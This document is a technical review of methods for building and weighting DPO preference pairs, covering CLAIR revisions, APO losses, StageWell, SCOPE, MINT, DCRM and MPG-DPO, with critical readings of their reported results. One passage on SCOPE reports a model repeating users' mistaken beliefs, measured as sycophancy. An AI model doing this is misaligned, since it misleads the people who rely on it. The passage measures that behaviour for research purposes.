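| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the model's answer | The model's answer | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | The better of two answers from the model, as GPT-4-turbo judged them | The other answer | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two UltraFeedback answers from other models | The other answer | 18.05 | 1,203 |
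| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer, written from scratch | The model's answer | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The paper's claim that CLAIR produces the best contrasts "by a wide margin" holds against Stronger Preferred, but two independent answers from the same model come surprisingly close to the revised pairs on both measures. Jaccard similarity ignores word order, so two answers on the same topic can score fairly high even if they have no sentence in common.

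The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Training on CLAIR pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 41.45% to 49.10%, a gain of 7.65 percentage points that closed 45% of its gap with GPT-4-turbo. The higher score is optimistic because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their results on the same test. The average gain across the checkpoints was 2.93 points. The abstract gives the dataset size as 32,000 pairs, but about 29,000 remained after filtering.

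### The loss matters as much as the pairs

That result did not come from DPO. The DPO loss requires only that the implicit reward of the chosen response end up above that of the rejected one, which can happen while the probability of both falls. If the chosen response is better than anything the model would normally write, a fall in its probability is undesirable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore designed Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that fix the direction of each change. They tested two versions:

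$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected response's likelihood more, which suits data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's usual output. As expected, APO-down worked best on the off-policy dataset, where about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

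Here is the gain of the best checkpoint in each run, in points, on the June and August 2024 editions of the test:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +3.65 / +4.25 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 | +2.70 / +4.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / +1.65 |

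With plain DPO, CLAIR never beat the on-policy judge. With APO-zero, it led by 3.0 points in June, or about 30 of the 988 questions, and by 0.6 in August. The failure of Stronger Preferred is a clearer finding. That dataset also used GPT-4-turbo for every chosen response, but did not limit how it differed from the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses changed in much the same way during training on the two datasets, but the test results differed greatly. They attribute this to most of the differences in CLAIR pairs being real improvements, whereas many in Stronger Preferred were irrelevant.

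The experiment shows the value of small contrasts, but it does not isolate a single dimension, because the revision prompt asks for an answer that is "clearer, more correct, and more engaging". In one published example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and the model's answer gives the number in Paris as two at one point. The revision corrects the count, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and drops the answer's closing question.

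Additions like these probably affect response length. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions, DPO on CLAIR pairs made responses 966 characters longer on average. DPO on the on-policy judge's pairs made them 341 characters longer, and DPO on the off-policy judge's pairs made them 158 shorter. APO-zero on CLAIR pairs added 520 characters. The length filter evidently left much of the length difference in the training signal, and the paper suggests instructing the reviser not to make answers longer.

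The overall gain also hid an off-target effect, a change the training was not supposed to cause. The best CLAIR model's score rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on trivia questions from TriviaQA but fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on academic questions from MMLU. Scores on the MMLU questions also fell for the best models from the other three datasets.

### Rewriting one dimension and checking the rest

Suppose that a developer wants pairs that differ only in truthfulness, and that the model explains the seasons like this:

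> Earth has seasons because its distance from the Sun changes during the year. When it is summer in the north, it is winter in the south.

An instruction to improve the answer might produce:

> Good question! Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted by about 23 degrees, so each half of the planet gets more direct sunlight for part of the year. That is why summer in the north is winter in the south.

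An instruction to correct false claims and change nothing else might produce:

> Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted as it orbits the Sun. When it is summer in the north, it is winter in the south.

The developer can then score all three answers on the target dimension and on some others, with a separate call to the judge model for each. The scores below are invented but plausible:

| | Truthfulness | Detail | Friendliness | Words |
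|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| Free rewrite | 5 | 4 | 4 | 41 |
| Restricted rewrite | 5 | 2 | 3 | 26 |

Both rewrites have a dimension gap of +3 on truthfulness. The free rewrite also has gaps of +2 on detail and +1 on friendliness, and it is 15 words longer. It is the better answer for most purposes, but training on it would teach the model to open with a compliment as well as to state the astronomy correctly. The developer would keep the restricted rewrite and send the free one back to the rewriter.

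One clean example is little evidence that all 10,000 pairs differ only in truthfulness, so the developer also needs to check the whole set. One way is to train a simple classifier to predict the chosen response using only features other than truthfulness, such as length, formatting and scores on other dimensions. Accuracy near 50% means these features don't predict the label. If accuracy is much higher, the language model can learn from them too.

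When a stronger model writes every chosen response, its phrasing may be one of the cues that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. To weaken this cue, developers can also take a correct answer, have the same model insert a false claim, and use the altered version as the rejected response.

### StageWell's one-dimension repairs

In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a whole preference dataset from restricted rewrites. The dataset contains Chinese conversations in which an assistant supports students with everyday distress, moving through six stages from building trust to summing up. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the models still gave some poor replies. A judge model scored them on five dimensions: how well a reply fits what the user wrote, whether it acknowledges the user's feelings, whether its advice is feasible,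 whether the advice sounds mature, and whether the Chinese is natural.

A rewriter then repaired each poor reply on one named dimension, keeping the conversation and its current stage fixed. The repaired reply became the chosen response, and the original became the rejected one. This produced 1,849 pairs, with 273 to 449 for each dimension.

For each dimension, the rewriter's prompt gives an instruction and lists likely side effects to avoid. For feasibility, the rewriter must reduce the advice to one small step that the user can take immediately, without turning it into a checklist or vague encouragement. For acknowledgment, it must respond to the feeling before moving on, without preaching or becoming theatrically gentle. Every rewrite must also stay close to the original length, serve the same stage of the conversation, and introduce no new facts or safety risks.

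In one published pair, a student plans to touch an eraser in their pocket the next time their father reaches for their homework. The rejected reply describes the eraser as "quietly saying" that it is there for them, while the chosen reply tells the student to touch it for three seconds and not to worry about speaking. In another pair, a student has done badly in an exam and doesn't want to talk to anyone. The rejected reply recommends listing their mistakes and making a new study plan, while the chosen reply recognises the week of hard work and the disappointment. This second revision is meant to improve acknowledgment, but it also removes all the advice, which shows how hard it is to change one dimension of a short reply without changing another.

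Wang and colleagues checked the lengths of the replies in their pairs, which were well balanced overall. Rejected replies averaged 46.17 characters and chosen replies 44.10, and the chosen reply was shorter in 53.5% of pairs. That share ranged from about 46% in the goal-setting stage to 61% in the stage on hope for the future. It may be lower in the goal-setting stage because the prompt lets the rewriter add length to make advice more feasible, and only that stage is scored for feasibility.

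Repairing one dimension at a time can also produce chosen replies that still aren't good answers. In this dataset, only 39% of the rejected replies were weak on a single dimension, and 56% were weak on three. If the rewriter followed its instructions, many chosen replies improved on the target dimension but still had two serious faults.

Wang and colleagues trained four open models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, first on complete example conversations and then with DPO on the repaired pairs. Averages across the four were:

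| Measure | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 2.670 | 3.821 | 3.993 |
| Correct stage of the conversation | 42.4% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| Conversations with a critical safety or accuracy failure | 20.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. DPO added a modest 0.17 to quality, and the gain appeared in all four models. All five dimensions improved on average, by between 0.09 for acknowledgment and 0.22 for fit. The models trained on all the repairs together, so these results can't show whether feasibility pairs improve feasibility without changing naturalness. Testing that would require a separate model for each set of pairs. A judge using the same dimensions also selected the faults and graded the finished models, which favours the method.

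### The same two responses under different prompts

Some qualities depend on how a response relates to its prompt, so rewriting the response alone is not enough. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied one such quality, whether a model trusts added information only when it is reliable. When a question comes with a note that gives the wrong answer, a model that would have answered correctly without the note often follows it.

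If every training pair contrasts a correct response with one that follows a misleading note, the chosen response always disagrees with the note. A model can then lower the loss by learning to distrust all notes.

Their method, SCOPE, breaks this link by changing the prompt, and it uses the ordinary DPO loss. Sun and colleagues searched 5,000 questions for those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a misleading note. The wrong answer became the rejected response, and the model's own correct answer normally became the chosen one. They then placed the same two responses under four versions of the prompt, in equal numbers: with the misleading note, with no note, with a note that gives the correct answer, and with an irrelevant note. When the note is correct, the chosen response agrees with it and the rejected one does not, so disagreeing with every note now raises the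 loss.

The researchers tested the method on two small open models, using 1,000 separate questions. The last column gives the percentage of questions that a model got wrong with a misleading note, counting only those it got right without a note.

| Model and training | No note | Misleading note | Correct note | Irrelevant note | Flipped to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
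| DPO on misleading notes only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no extra training | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| DPO on misleading notes only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

Training Llama on misleading notes alone improved its resistance to them by nearly nine points, but its accuracy with a correct note fell by 22 points. A test with only clean and misleading prompts would not have shown this drop. SCOPE improved resistance about as much on both models without the loss. The rate of flipped answers fell by roughly half for Qwen3-4B and about a third for Llama, although the paper's conclusion describes it as roughly halved for both.

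Sun and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen3-4B with parts removed. Replacing the matched pairs with random ones raised the flip rate from 16.3% to 23.6%. Leaving out the correct notes produced the lowest flip rate, 15.7%, but lowered accuracy with a correct note by 1.5 points. All these results come from a single training seed, and the uncertainty on most of the Qwen scores is about a point, so the smaller differences may be noise.

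The behaviour carried over only partly to sycophancy, in which a model repeats a user's mistaken belief. On 300 examples, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.3%, but the rate at which it followed the user's bias stayed at 18%.

### Does contrast help, or do better answers?

Pan and colleagues challenge the idea behind all these methods, arguing that contrast helps mainly because efforts to increase it tend to produce better chosen responses. In their formula, a rejected distribution can change greatly where chosen responses are rare without much affecting the ratio elsewhere. But without good chosen responses, training has nothing good to reinforce.

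Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When the worst response was always rejected, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% and the TruthfulQA score from 56.1 to 62.2. When the best response was always chosen, changing the rejected response had a much smaller effect, and the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. The paper reports no steady trend in this second set of results, but on UltraFeedback three of the five tests improved at every step as the rejected response got worse.

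In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and widened the gap in reward-model score by using worse rejected responses. The win rate rose by 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in another. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

The CLAIR experiments support part of this argument. The two responses in a revised pair were only slightly more alike than two answers from the same model, but GPT-4-turbo had improved every chosen response. Better chosen responses could therefore explain CLAIR's lead over the on-policy judge at least as well as the greater similarity within pairs could.

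Stronger Preferred is much harder to explain that way. Its chosen responses should be at least as good as CLAIR's revisions, since GPT-4-turbo wrote them without having to preserve a weaker model's text. The August results support this: supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen responses gained 5.05 points for Stronger Preferred and 2.70 for CLAIR. (The June fine-tuning figures are less dependable because the CLAIR and on-policy rows are identical.) When training also used the rejected responses, the order reversed. Stronger Preferred then gained at most 2.25 points, with a paired version of KTO, another preference loss, while CLAIR gained up to 5.95.

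Pan and colleagues varied how much better the chosen response was on a single overall score, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues varied how many other differences came with the improvement. A pair can have a large score gap and few other differences, like the corrected answer about the seasons, or a small gap and dozens of differences. Pan and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the chosen and rejected responses are independent, but a response and its revision are not.

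Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on SCOPE's prompts and chosen responses, without the rejected ones. This cut the flip rate almost as far as SCOPE did on Qwen3-4B, to 17.4%, and marginally further on Llama, to 20.4%. But Llama's accuracy with a correct note fell to 73.5%, against 80.0% for SCOPE. The chosen responses alone were enough to teach resistance here, but training on the full pairs better preserved Llama's use of correct notes.

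The choice of starting response therefore matters when a developer writes pairs on one dimension. If the starting response has several faults, repairing one leaves a chosen response that still has most of them, as with many of StageWell's repairs. According to Pan and colleagues' evidence, this limits what the model can gain. A starting response that is weak on the target dimension but strong on the others produces a pair with a single difference and a chosen response worth imitating.

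## Selecting pairs from existing data by dimension

Many datasets already contain several scored responses to each prompt, so a developer can search them for suitable pairs instead of creating pairs by rewriting. Rewriting takes at least one call to a strong model for every pair, plus checks that the rewrite changed only what it should. To select from existing data, the developer chooses which two responses to pair for each prompt and which of the resulting pairs to train on.

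### Four rules, four pairs

Suppose a prompt has four responses, A to D, each scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on brevity. A is helpful but long, C is short but nearly useless, and B and D are in between.

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The developer ranks the responses by some rule, then marks the top one as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. Four simple rules give four different pairs:

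| Ranking rule | Pair | Helpfulness gap | Brevity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | A over D | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | C over D | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Brevity alone | C over A | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Lower of the two scores | B over C | +0.4 | −0.3 |

C is the chosen response under two of these rules and the rejected response under another. Its scores don't change, so the rule alone determines whether DPO raises or lowers its probability.

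All four are conflicting pairs. Ranking by brevity alone selects the pair with the widest brevity gap, but that pair has an even wider helpfulness gap in the wrong direction. Only one pair in the pool, B over D, improves on both dimensions, and none of the rules selects it. A developer who wants shorter answers without losing helpfulness could choose the pair with the widest brevity gap among those in which helpfulness doesn't fall. That pair is B over D, with a brevity gap of only 0.2.

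A weighted sum can also rule out a response whatever the weights. A comes first with equal weights and C with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but B never wins outright. Its scores lie exactly halfway between those of A and C, so its total is always the average of theirs and can't exceed both. If B scored 0.58 on each dimension, it would still be on the Pareto front of this pool, but no weighted sum would choose it.

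### Ranking by the weakest dimension

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, propose a rule that favours responses like B. They keep the ordinary DPO loss and change only the ranking of the candidates. Their starting point is the generalized mean of two scores, a and b:

$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number p sets how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on the other. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a gain on either dimension fully offsets an equal loss on the other. As p falls, the lower score counts for more, and as p goes to minus infinity the mean becomes the lower score itself. MINT uses that limit and breaks ties by the sum. For the four responses above, the formula gives:

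| p | A | B | C | D | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | A over D |
| 1 (average) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | A over D |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | B over D |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | B over C |
| −∞ (lower score) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B over C |

The geometric mean happens to find the one pair without a conflict. All the experiments in the paper use the lower score.

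Tu and colleagues' description of the rejected response as the most lopsided candidate fits C but not every case. A response that scores 0.1 on both dimensions would rank below C despite being perfectly balanced. The rule also assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing on every dimension. If a judge model scores brevity more strictly than helpfulness, brevity will usually be the lower score, and the rule will come close to selecting on brevity alone. The scale of each rubric therefore has much the same effect as a weight, even though MINT needs no weight vector.

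The main test used conversations in which an assistant offers emotional support. Tu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example conversations. This model then wrote eight candidate replies for each turn, with prompts that steered some toward practical help and others toward rapport. A frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored every reply on two dimensions, action (is the help specific and usable?) and emotional quality (is the reply warm, validating and well timed?). The researchers discarded turns where the two selected replies differed by less than 0.25 in their lower score, and trained on 1,956 pairs. Results on 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations were:

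| Score | Fine-tuned model | After MINT |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Emotional quality | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Lower of the two, averaged over turns | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Difference between the two, averaged over turns | 0.26 | 0.16 |

This is a large improvement over a rather weak baseline. In ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, the lower score averaged 0.147 for the fine-tuned model, 0.292 for MINT, and 0.315 for the original Llama model, which had none of this training. MINT led the original model by 0.328 on the first turn, but the two were level by the fifth.

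Results were similar in price negotiation. The researchers applied MINT directly to Gemma-3-27B, without fine-tuning it first, and its lower score on single turns rose from 0.583 to 0.657. In full negotiations, a lead of 0.077 on the opening turn shrank to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method corrects imbalance in proportion to the starting model's imbalance, and only while that model stays unbalanced.

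The same judge selected the training pairs and scored the results, using the same rubrics. The gains therefore show that DPO trained the models to produce what this judge scores highly, which may or may not be better support. The paper also reports that MINT's replies scored higher and were more balanced than those of the human supporters, but that comparison depends on the same 8-billion-parameter judge.

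A more basic gap is that the paper reports no model trained on pairs selected by a weighted sum, even though it argues that such sums lead models to improve on the easy dimension and neglect the hard one. This test would have taken fairly little extra work, because the researchers had stored every candidate's scores and could have built the pairs without running the judge again. Picking the best of eight replies by almost any sensible rule might have produced much of the gain. Both scores rose by around 0.2, which one would also hope to see from pairs selected by the average of the two.

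A hard gate limits trade-offs more strictly, since a response that fails one requirement can't win however well it does on the other. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained models with both a sum and a hard gate on an engine-design task, where a design had to be feasible and meet a target for mass. In an early round with 1,600 pairs, the model mostly learned the easier requirement, feasibility. DPO raised the share of feasible designs from 26% to 87%, but the share that met both requirements rose only from 2.6% to 9.5%.

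In the later, matched runs, using the sum didn't make the models neglect feasibility. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed designs, 97.0% were feasible with the sum and 91.6% with the gate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 98.4% and 95.3%, so nearly all failed designs under either rule failed on mass. These percentages cover only failed designs, so they don't show which rule produced more successful ones.

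### Keeping only the widest gaps

Once each prompt has a pair, a developer can rank the pairs by their dimension gap and train on those with the largest gaps. The rationale draws on the delta learning hypothesis, from the 2025 paper of that name. The hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model when the chosen response is merely better than the rejected one, even if the model could already write something better than both.

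*Decomposing the Delta* tested this on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model. The chosen solutions came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, both much weaker than Nemotron-8B. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, s1-7B scores 18.5% and Nemotron-8B scores 61.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on s1-7B's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on pairs of solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong.

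This result is in tension with Pan and colleagues' argument that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Both effects may be real, because one study used chat tasks and the other used mathematics. If the chosen solution is worse than the model's usual output, most of the benefit presumably comes from lowering the probability of the rejected solution.

To see what the gaps consist of, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score each solution from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, taking the mean of five runs:

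| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Use of the values and constraints in the problem, with nothing invented |
| Strategy coherence | A sensible overall plan for this type of problem |
| Step coherence | Steps that each follow from the one before |
| Computational precision | Correct arithmetic, signs and algebra |
| Signal-to-noise | Few repetitions, digressions or comments about the work itself |

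They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and drew the chosen ones from progressively stronger models. As the source of chosen solutions went from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B, the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 in step coherence, from 1.06 to 1.77 in factuality and from 0.53 to 1.34 in signal-to-noise. Scores on mathematics hardly changed as the gaps grew, while scores on science and coding, which the training data didn't cover, improved. The paper attributes the improvement to the wider gaps. But all five gaps grew roughly together, and the model that wrote the chosen solutions also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one dimension.

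Correct final answers mattered less than one might expect in an experiment that paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems in every combination of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training, and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on each of the four combinations. The usual arrangement, preferring a right answer to a wrong one, worked best, but even the reverse improved on the starting model.

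The paper infers by elimination that much of the signal must lie in the quality of the reasoning. But if DPO raises the score even when the correctness labels are reversed, some of the gain may have little to do with what the labels express. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of selecting pairs.

The selection experiment started from 16,500 pairs, each with a chosen solution from s1-32B and a rejected one from s1-3B. For each of the five dimensions, the researchers trained separately on the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in that dimension. Training on 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests, 2.32 on the harder ones and 0.845 on science. On the harder mathematics tests, training on the full set gave 60% accuracy, and every 5,000-pair subset came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting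 by step coherence was generally best or close to it across subset sizes and tests.

The untrained model averages 56.4% on the four harder tests, so training on the full set added about 3.6 points. A difference of 0.65 points is nearly a fifth of that gain, but it is small for these tests, since two of the four are single years of the AIME with 30 problems each.

The experiment has no random subset of the same size for comparison, so its result could come from careful selection or from diminishing returns to more data. Perhaps any 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs would have done as well. The correctness experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because it gained up to 1.9 points on mathematics from 3,500 problems without selecting for wide gaps. However, its solutions came from a different model, so it can't serve as a control.

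Overlap between the subsets makes it hard to credit step coherence in particular. At 1,000 pairs, the sets selected by step coherence and by strategy coherence were 87.1% the same, so only about 129 pairs in each were different. The sets for factuality and signal-to-noise overlapped by 28.1%, still well above the 6% or so that two random draws of 1,000 from this pool would share. Overlap increased with subset size, which is partly to be expected, since random draws of 5,000 would share about 30%. All five rankings probably put the same kind of pair near the top, one in which s1-3B's solution had broken down altogether. The paper supports selecting pairs with a wide gap in reasoning quality, but it gives much weaker grounds for preferring one aspect of that quality over another.

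### Discounting the other differences

A pair with a wide gap may also differ in many ways that the developer doesn't care about. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair by how much of the difference between its responses is the wanted kind. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here r_Δ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected response's. The distance e_Δ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Two pairs with a reward margin of 0.04 both have a numerator of about 0.01. If the first pair has e_Δ = 100 and p_Δ = 20, its DCRM is 0.01/121, or about 0.00008. If the second has e_Δ = 400 and p_Δ = 100, its DCRM is 0.01/501, or about 0.00002. The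 first pair therefore has about four times as much improvement per unit of distance.

The published version uses a single overall score from the reward model, so it doesn't target a dimension. A developer could instead put the gap on one dimension in the numerator. Selection would then favour pairs with a wide gap on that dimension and few other differences to learn from. One risk is that a trivial improvement between two nearly identical responses can get a high value because the denominator is so small.

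Huang and Goyal also ran a useful comparison of labels. For 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they paired a response from Gemma-2-9B-IT with one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a weaker model. In one dataset, the reward model picked the chosen response, and about 70% of its picks came from Gemma. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. The pairs were identical apart from the labels. After DPO, Llama-2-7B-Chat changed as follows:

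| Labels | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Reward model's pick | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| Always Gemma | 9.0 | 6.7 |

The version trained on fixed labels began to use emojis and bold text. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emoji tokens, and the same kinds of token were more common in the chosen responses.

*Decomposing the Delta* recommends making the gap between the two generating models as wide as possible, and it labelled its weak-model pairs by which model wrote each response. This labelling may have worked because s1-32B was so much better than s1-3B (55.0% against 4.8% on AIME 2024) that few labels were wrong. When the two models are closer in ability, scoring each pair appears to be worthwhile.

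To use DCRM for selection, Huang and Goyal took five responses per prompt from a model and compared two ways of pairing them. The usual way pairs the response with the highest reward and the one with the lowest. Theirs considers every combination and takes the pair with the highest DCRM. They did the same with pools that combined five responses from each of two models. Here are AlpacaEval win rates, adjusted for length, with the usual pairing first and DCRM second:

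| Model in training | Its own responses | Mistral's responses | Two other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.4 / 22.4 | 15.5 / 17.4 | 16.2 / 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.8 / 24.8 | 19.4 / 21.7 | 21.7 / 24.5 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 27.0 / 28.1 | 23.0 / 26.7 | 24.4 / 26.1 |

DCRM does at least as well in every cell. The last column comes from the paper's appendix. The main text compares DCRM with a single response from each model, which makes the gain for Llama-3.2 look like 4.5 points. The gain is 2.8 points when both methods choose from the same pool. Results on Arena-Hard are less consistent, and Llama-2 did slightly worse with DCRM in two of its three runs.

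Selecting for closeness alone works less well. When the researchers removed the reward margin from the formula and took the most similar pair, Llama-2 scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval instead of 22.4. Across all their trained models, average DCRM in the training data had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. DCRM's correlation with the gain on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was only 0.20.

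Reselection removes surprisingly little of the noise. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs per dataset, then counted the differences that both concerned a quality the reward model measures and favoured the chosen response. In pairs of Llama-3.2's own responses, the share was 43.3% with the usual pairing and 44.8% with DCRM. For Llama-2, it fell from 41.8% to 41.5%. More than half of the prominent differences were still irrelevant or in the wrong direction with DCRM, which leaves plenty of room for the restricted rewrites described in the previous section to do better.

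### Using dimensions to decide which pairs to label

Besides determining labels, dimension scores can help a developer who wants a particular person's verdicts avoid asking questions whose answers are already clear. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called MPG-DPO. During training, the model writes eight responses to a prompt, the method selects two, the user says which is better overall, and DPO updates the model on that pair.

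The selection relies on what earlier choices imply about the user's weights. Take a user who once accepted a loss of 0.3 in brevity for a gain of 0.7 in helpfulness, and another time accepted the reverse. If this user weighs the two dimensions consistently, the weight on helpfulness must be between 0.3 and 0.7. The four responses from the start of this section have these totals at the two extremes:

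| Response | Helpfulness weight 0.3 | Helpfulness weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 |

D loses to B at both extremes, and therefore at every weight in between, so there is no point in asking about it. For each remaining pair, the method finds the largest lead that either response can have under the permitted weights and takes the smaller of the two leads. A beats C by 0.38 at one extreme and loses by 0.18 at the other, which gives 0.18. The other two pairs give 0.09. The user therefore compares A with C, and the answer narrows the range of possible weights. (The full method works with five dimensions and allows for error in its predictions of the scores.)

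This method looks for conflicting pairs, which is nearly the opposite of selecting pairs with wide gaps in one direction. It also still uses an overall label. The method uses the dimensions to choose which question to ask the user, and DPO then trains on the user's answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared selection rules with the same number of dimension scores and the same number of user verdicts. A large language model, Kimi-K3, played the user. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, with standard deviations of about 0.2 over three training runs:

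| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Widest predicted gap in overall reward | 58.7 / 54.7 | 56.8 / 53.1 |
| Greatest uncertainty about dimension scores | 59.0 / 54.8 | 57.0 / 53.3 |
| Most information about the user's weights | 59.2 / 55.0 | 57.1 / 53.5 |
| MPG-DPO | 60.7 / 56.0 | 58.3 / 54.5 |

MPG-DPO leads by at least a point throughout. Ordinary online DPO, which trains on a sampled pair without any of these selection rules, scored 59.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen and 56.8 with Mistral, so picking the widest predicted gap brought no benefit. The labels help explain why the results on existing data were different. A finished dataset already has labels, and a wide gap suggests that a label is right. But when each new label costs money, a developer who picks pairs with a wide predicted gap pays for answers that are easy to guess.

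The ablations are harder to interpret because the steps do fairly separate jobs but interact strongly. Keeping the filter but choosing a random pair from the remaining responses gave 59.0 on AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen, and selecting for disagreement without the filter gave 58.9. A version with both steps that ignored the user's earlier choices, and discarded a response only when another beat it on every dimension, gave 59.2. Each reduced version performs about as well as online DPO, and the gain of 1.7 points appears only when all the parts are used together.

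Kimi-K3 also wrote the scoring rubrics for the five dimensions, so the scores may have reflected this user's standards unusually well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why adding dimensions improved the results. They also tried three other language models as the user, and each judged the finished models as well. On AlpacaEval 2, the lead over the best baseline was 1.3 points with Qwen3.8-27B as the user and 0.9 with Kimi-K2.6. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it was 0.1, well within the variation between runs.

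## Weighting dimensions inside the DPO loss

Selection changes which pairs a model trains on but not the loss. A developer can instead keep every pair and put the weight vector into the loss. Papers describe two such operations in nearly the same words, but the two lead to different models. One computes a DPO loss for each dimension, multiplies it by that dimension's weight, and adds up the results. The other adds up the dimensions' rewards and trains the model on the total.

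### Adding losses or adding rewards

Take two responses, A and B, and let d_k be A's lead in reward on dimension k. Suppose that labels on each dimension follow the Bradley-Terry model, so A wins on dimension k with probability σ(d_k). Let m be A's lead in implicit reward under the model in training. For this pair, the weighted sum of DPO losses is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\sum_k w_k\Big(\sigma(d_k)\log\sigma(m) + \big(1-\sigma(d_k)\big)\log\sigma(-m)\Big)$$

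Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of m. For comparison, the second line has the best value when the model trains on the weighted sum of rewards:

$$\text{adding losses:}\quad \sigma(m) = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma(d_k)$$

$$\text{adding rewards:}\quad m = \sum_k w_k\, d_k$$

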